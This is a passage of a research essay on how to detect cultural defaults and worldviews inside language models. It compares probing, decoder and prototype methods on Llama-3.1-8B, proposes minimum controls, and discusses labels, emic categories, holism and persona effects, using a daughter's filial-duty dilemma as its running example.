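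Many of these studies use one language model to rate another, and the judge may have a default culture too. For CultureLens, people and two judge models labelled the same 65 answers. People accepted 59% of them as matching the custom, and the judges accepted about 49%. The judges' strictness would distort a comparison between countries only if it varied by country. The check had only 105 human labels for 75 countries, so it couldn't have detected such variation. The judges were given the documented custom, which should reduce their reliance on their own assumptions.

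### Is Llama's default American or Japanese?

These problems help to explain why three methods give different answers about default cultures. All three were applied to Llama-3.1-8B:

| | CultureLens | CulTrace | Country prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country in the prompt | Compares prompts with and without one | Yes | No |
| What it measures | How far naming a country moves the activation before the answer | Which wrong cultures a decoder mentions | Which country's features the finished answer activates |
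| Apparent default | United States | Japan | United States and United Kingdom |

The CultureLens measurement is closest to the usual meaning of a default. If naming the United States changes little, the model was presumably already treating the scenario as American. Naming the United Kingdom had the second smallest effect in Llama. A country's name might also cause a smaller shift just because it is common in the training text. Naming the countries in a task where culture is irrelevant, such as arithmetic, would test this. However, the correlation between a country's shift and its gain from being named was still 0.46 in Llama without the English-speaking countries. *The Culture Within* acknowledges that the result is correlational and comes from a single token position.

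Khanuja and colleagues' country prototypes also point to the United States and the United Kingdom. Their published percentages are for Gemma-2-9B, but they report similar trends in their other models, including Llama. These results describe the models' finished answers and not the assumptions behind them.

CulTrace's questions all name a culture, so Japan appears as a mistake in the decoder's description, not as an assumption that fills a gap in the prompt. Japan was the most common mistake for all ten countries in BLEnD, including the United States. Yu and colleagues call Japan Llama's default culture, but they also interpret the decoder's low accuracy on American questions as a sign that the model defaults to the United States. By that reasoning, a country could count as a default whether the decoder mentions it too often or too rarely. The accuracy on American questions also varies between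 datasets. The decoder correctly named the United States 38% of the time on BLEnD but 58% on CANDLE, where it identified the United States more accurately than any of the other nine countries.

The experiment by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suggests why Japan appears. They excluded countries where the prompt's language is official and counted how often the models chose each of the others. Five of the eight models chose Japan most often, two chose the United States, and one chose the two equally often. In English, Japan came up about 27 times per 100 questions, compared with a combined 31 for all countries where English is an official language.

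But an instruction to pick a place encourages a model to give an interesting example. Someone from Ohio might choose Japan when asked to describe a culture's dances, and still assume that a host opens a present at once. Japan may be the model's stock example of "a culture", like the Inuit for Ministral's decoder, while the United States is its default when a prompt doesn't mention culture. If so, the CulTrace result doesn't conflict with the other two. For Llama-3.1-8B, this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested a newer Llama model and looked only at its answers.

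*Location Not Found* (2026) supports the second half of this explanation. It gave 32 models questions whose answers depend on a place that the question leaves out. The models tended to give answers that are right for the United States, even in other languages, and this bias was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues similarly found that clear signs of their models' preferences first appeared after this kind of training. Both defaults may therefore come in large part from how developers turn a model into an assistant.

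Researchers could test whether the methods really disagree by applying all three to the same CultureLens scenarios with no country specified. They would measure the shifts, run the decoder on the same activations, and compare those activations with the country prototypes before the model writes anything. If the decoder still named Japan while the other two methods indicated the United States, that would be good reason to suspect the decoder.

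### Minimum controls

A study that claims to have found a cultural pattern inside a model should at least do the following:

- Test probes on countries that were absent from training, and then on whole regions.
- Train the same probe on shuffled country scores and on an irrelevant regional quantity.
- Report what a classifier can predict from the words of the prompt alone.
- Choose layers, features and steering strengths on separate data, and say how many were tried.
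- Change the activations to test whether the model uses the information, and compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length and of a plain prompt.
- Repeat the main result in another language, with names exchanged between countries, and with both free answers and multiple choice.
- Have people who know the cultures check the judge model, with enough answers from each region to detect a bias.

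*The Culture Within* meets several of these conditions, but it uses only English prompts, so it can't show whether Llama would still look American when prompted in Indonesian.

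## Can a worldview be found by looking for labelled directions?

Suppose a probe passes all of these tests. It scores how strongly a text puts duty to parents above a person's own plans, it works for regions absent from its training data, and steering along its direction changes the model's advice. The model then has a direction for filial duty and can use it. We would still know little about the model's worldview, even with better statistics.

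A woman might ask a model whether to take a job abroad or move home to look after her ageing mother. The direction captures how much weight the answer gives to the mother's claim, but not why. The daughter may owe care in return for her upbringing, or her religion may require it. The reason would matter if the mother had abandoned her as a child, because a duty to repay would then require very little, while the religious duty might be as strong as before.

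### Countries as labels

To train such a probe, a researcher needs labelled texts, and the easiest label is the survey score of the country a text is about. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework or similar questionnaires and covered 32 countries and regions. Only 16 to 21% of the variance in values, depending on the dimension, was between countries, and the rest was within them.

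To see what this means, take two countries of equal size, where individualism follows bell curves with the same spread. If d is the distance between their averages, in standard deviations within a country, then

share between countries = (d/2)² / ((d/2)² + 1)

A share of 20% corresponds to d = 1, since 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from the less individualist country will be the more individualist one about 24% of the time. Predicting people's individualism from their country alone would give a correlation of √0.20, or about 0.45.

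The real figures don't describe individuals directly, because each data point is the average of a sample, such as a class of students. The share may be even smaller among individuals. Taras and colleagues cite a re-analysis of Hofstede's data in which country explained only 1 to 7% of the variance in answers, although single answers are also noisier than averages.

Occupation accounted for more of the variance than country on some dimensions. With only seven categories, it accounted for about half of the variance in power distance. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. Economic freedom and long-term unemployment also accounted for nearly half of the variance in power distance. That result is harder to interpret because both are characteristics of whole countries,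 so it's odd that they accounted for more than country itself, unless values changed over time along with the economy.

Taras and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of values Hofstede studied, and accept that country may be the best grouping for language or customs. Filial duty involves both values and customs. How a family mourns a grandfather may depend mostly on the country, while a daughter's willingness to give up a career for her mother may depend more on her class and education.

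Research on language models has mostly used the convenient labels. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) reviewed 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture. As a proxy, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. The other groupings followed Western debates about diversity, so caste, for example, rarely appeared. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers and found that dataset builders still rely more on coarse proxies than on social science frameworks.

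However, these tools don't have to group people by country. Kim and colleagues trained their political probes on scores for individual lawmakers, and a probe for culture could likewise be trained on occupation, caste or generation. A researcher could write prompts from lawyers and construction workers in both Shanghai and Manhattan, then train one probe on occupation and another on city. Comparing how well the two directions predict the model's advice about the ageing mother would show which grouping matters more for that advice.

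Communities could also supply the labels. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) recommends involving them in designing and validating tests, and recording their disagreements as data. If 60% of a group call the daughter's choice dutiful and 40% don't, a probe could learn to predict that split instead of a single verdict.

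The figures from Taras and colleagues also describe people, and a model may represent people inaccurately. A model that learned about China mainly from generalisations could represent Chinese people as much more alike than they are. Country would then be a good label for the model's activations even though it is a poor one for the population. This exaggerated similarity would itself be a cultural assumption, and a probe trained on countries might be a good way to find it.

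### Whose categories?

Even with better labels, researchers still have to decide what to label. Anthropologists distinguish emic categories, which members of a culture use themselves, from etic ones, which outsiders apply to compare cultures. The linguist Kenneth Pike took the terms from "phonemic" and "phonetic". The p in "pin" comes with a puff of air that a phonetician can measure, and the p in "spin" doesn't. English speakers treat the two as the same sound, but in Hindi the difference can change one word into another.

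The survey axes are etic, meaning that researchers defined them from outside the cultures they describe. Taras and colleagues point out that Hofstede developed his framework from a survey that wasn't originally meant for studying culture. He added long-term orientation later, through work with the psychologist Michael Bond, who had started from values that Chinese scholars listed. Taras and colleagues had to leave this dimension out because too few studies had used it, although it had the clearest origin among insiders.

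A probe learns the categories used to label its training set. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for filial duty on sentences about children who obey or disobey their parents. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that a son may gently object when his parents are wrong. The probe would probably score a respectful objection as weak duty, although a Confucian might consider it a good example of filial duty. Testing the probe on new sentences about obedience wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would be labelled with the same categories.

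Sparse autoencoders are a partial answer because they find features without anyone choosing the categories first. A feature might be active on a son's respectful objection, a visit to a grandfather's grave and a monthly payment to retired parents. But the feature still needs a label, and a language model that labels features automatically might call it "family relationships".

People who know the culture could name the features instead. *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes something similar for image generators, with insiders writing the prompts and judging the pictures. To name a feature, researchers could show people from several communities the texts that activate it most and ask what the texts have in common. If Chinese readers regularly answered *xiao*, the Confucian term for filial duty, while American readers answered "family", the automatic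 label would be missing something.

This would be slow with 16,000 features per layer, and it would miss any category that has no feature. A distinction that is rare in the autoencoder's training text may never get a feature.

### One direction, two outlooks

Even a category that insiders recognise is only one part of a worldview. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's view of culture as "webs of significance" that an observer has to interpret in detail. If Geertz is right, what filial duty means to someone depends on the other beliefs it is connected to, a kind of view that philosophers call holism.

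The problem also has a geometric form. Imagine two models whose activations have only two numbers. Both represent filial duty with the direction (1, 0), and both give a text about the daughter moving home the activation (2, 0). They differ in two other directions:

| | Model A: direction | Model A: score | Model B: direction | Model B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
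| Good rather than bad | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Free rather than trapped | (0, 1) | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 |

A probe for duty gives the same reading in both models, but Model A associates the daughter's return with something good, while Model B associates it with being trapped. Steering both models towards duty might make A's responses more approving and B's more sympathetic to the daughter's sacrifice. The models differ in the angles between their directions, which a probe for duty alone doesn't measure.

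Some assumptions don't show up even in the angles between directions. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the word *doxa* for what a society takes so much for granted that nobody presents it as a choice. When the daughter asks her question, she takes for granted that the decision is hers. In another family, it might belong to her parents or to the whole household.

Suppose that this assumption adds the same vector c to every activation. Texts in favour of the job have the average activation c + p, and texts in favour of the mother have c + q. The difference of means is

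v = (c + q) − (c + p) = q − p

so the assumption cancels out. A linear probe has the same problem, because its constant b absorbs anything that is the same for every text. Comparing two models wouldn't help either if both share the assumption. A researcher could restore the contrast by writing texts in which the household decides, but would first have to notice that this was an option. Ethnographies and readers from such families are a more likely source for this idea than a list of features.

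### Comparing whole structures

If a worldview lies in the connections, researchers can try to measure many connections at once. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* (ICML 2026) does this for cultural knowledge. It tests eight models with the same questions about 170 countries in nine domains, such as food, religion and currency. MBZUAI, the artificial intelligence university in Abu Dhabi, describes the method in *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026). For each country, the method records the probability that a model gives to every possible answer. Comparing these probabilities produces a table of how similar the model's answers are for each pair of countries.

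Two numbers then summarise the table. Effective rank estimates how many distinct patterns it contains. The usual formula is

effective rank = e^(−sum of p_i × log p_i)

where the p_i are the table's eigenvalues divided by their sum. Roughly, an eigenvalue measures how much of the table one independent pattern accounts for. The spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries agree. A spectral gap is the difference between the two largest eigenvalues, which we can work out for three countries:

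| | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three alike | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Two alike, one different | 2, 1, 0 | 1.9 | 1 |
| All different | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |

Most countries share the same few patterns for house numbers, while currencies have many patterns with little overlap between countries. Religion has a few patterns that divide countries into blocs, and food should have many patterns with regional clusters. But according to MBZUAI, the models treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine were unrelated to its neighbours'. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

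The human data support the claim about food only weakly. Eighty people from 16 regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They put national dishes near the country-specific end, along with currency, much as the models did. This ranking can't show whether people expect neighbouring countries to have similar dishes, so that part of the standard seems to come from the researchers.

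The scores seem to have some practical value. In 1,200 simulated conversations about recipes, the Llama models, which had scored well on structure, asked better questions and gave more suitable recommendations. But human volunteers who read a sample of the conversations found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

This method has the right form to answer holism, but it shows which countries a model treats as similar, and a worldview depends instead on how beliefs about duty, freedom and gratitude are connected. It also uses only the model's outputs, all of them in English.

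Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, compared concepts instead. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write 600 metaphors for time, death, success, family and freedom, using some prompts that named one of five countries and some that named none. An embedding model turned each metaphor into a vector. When the prompt named no country, metaphors for death were closer to the American metaphors than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. Metaphors for success were closer to the Japanese than to the American ones, and for family there was no significant difference.

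Chang and colleagues conclude that the model often expresses one dominant framework in local terms, but their examples look more like stereotypes. Of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, 17 described a clay pot that breaks so that the air inside rejoins the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy rather than Western thought. The distances probably also depend a lot on imagery. Two metaphors can both compare a family to a tree but imply completely different views of what a daughter owes her mother, so the result for family doesn't show that the model has a neutral view of it.

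### Whose outlook is it?

*Persona Perspectives* compares concepts inside the model, which is closer to what holism requires. But it found that the connections between concepts changed with the role the model was playing, which raises another problem.

The study gave eight models one of two instructions, "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". It compared the results with those for no instruction and for an instruction to be a helpful assistant. For each condition, it built 33 axes from pairs of opposite words, such as good–bad and collective–individual, and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of axes. It also measured the positions of 9,493 common words.

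Without an instruction, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis of Llama 3.1 8B had almost no correlation (0.02) with its position on the good–bad axis. With the liberal instruction, words on the liberal side tended to be on the good side (a correlation of 0.75), while with the conservative instruction, words on the conservative side did (0.79).

The similarities between "collective" and other words also changed with the instruction. Under the liberal instruction, "collective" had a cosine similarity of 0.38 with "successful" and 0.29 with "good", but both were close to zero under the conservative one. "Collective" here probably suggests unions and public programmes more than caring for ageing parents, so these figures are weak evidence about filial duty, though they do show the risk of treating collectivism as a single category.

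The changes resemble real differences between the two sides. *Persona Perspectives* trained word2vec separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two sets of word vectors correlated with the differences between the two roles at 0.64 on average across the eight models. The changes also affected Llama's judgements. Where two axes were more closely aligned in one role than in the other, steering along the first had a larger effect on ratings along the second. This correlation was 0.69 across 1,056 combinations.

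Part of the change may reflect what the model is about to say. The activations come from the end of prompts such as "Tell me your associations with" a given word, where a model playing a Democrat may be about to say something nice about "liberal". An axis built from such activations would include approval as well as politics. When the researchers instead averaged over all the tokens after the instruction, the differences between the roles kept almost the same pattern but were about half as large.

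Roles also affect the results of probes that stay fixed. The researchers trained probes for truth and moral acceptability on uncontroversial statements without a role, then applied them to disputed ones. For moral positions that conservatives tend to hold, the median probability of "acceptable" was, depending on the type of probe, 3 to 21% when Llama played a liberal and 67 to 97% when it played a conservative. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found a similar effect without an explicit instruction to play a role. Information that a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could look non-factual by the end, and vice versa.

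It is unclear whether these outlooks belong to the model or to the role, as with the models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues told to be tax accountants. An empty prompt doesn't fully solve this, since developers train chat models to act as assistants, which is also a role.

In every role, most of the probes remained accurate on ordinary statements, and "kind" remained close to "good". The axes of one role also partly predicted steering effects in the opposite role, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.57. But much of this shared structure may be knowledge of English and common sense, which liberals and conservatives also share.

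Llama's lean without an instruction is a better candidate for an outlook of its own. Llama tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones, and it rarely denied climate change even when playing a conservative. Accuracy may explain its answers to factual questions like that one, so the moral questions are better evidence. Yet without an instruction, "liberal" was no closer to "good" than "conservative" was, so a researcher who looked only at those two axes would have called the model neutral.

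To look for a stable outlook on filial duty, researchers could have a model play many roles, such as a Confucian official, a libertarian and a nurse, and measure how duty to parents aligns with gratitude, freedom and burden in each. They would then do the same with a model trained mainly on Chinese text. Alignments that stayed the same across all roles and both models could be common sense. If one model connected duty with burden in every role while the other connected it with gratitude, that would be good evidence of an outlook that doesn't depend on the role. Both models would have to answer the daughter's question in the same language, because otherwise the difference might come from the words.
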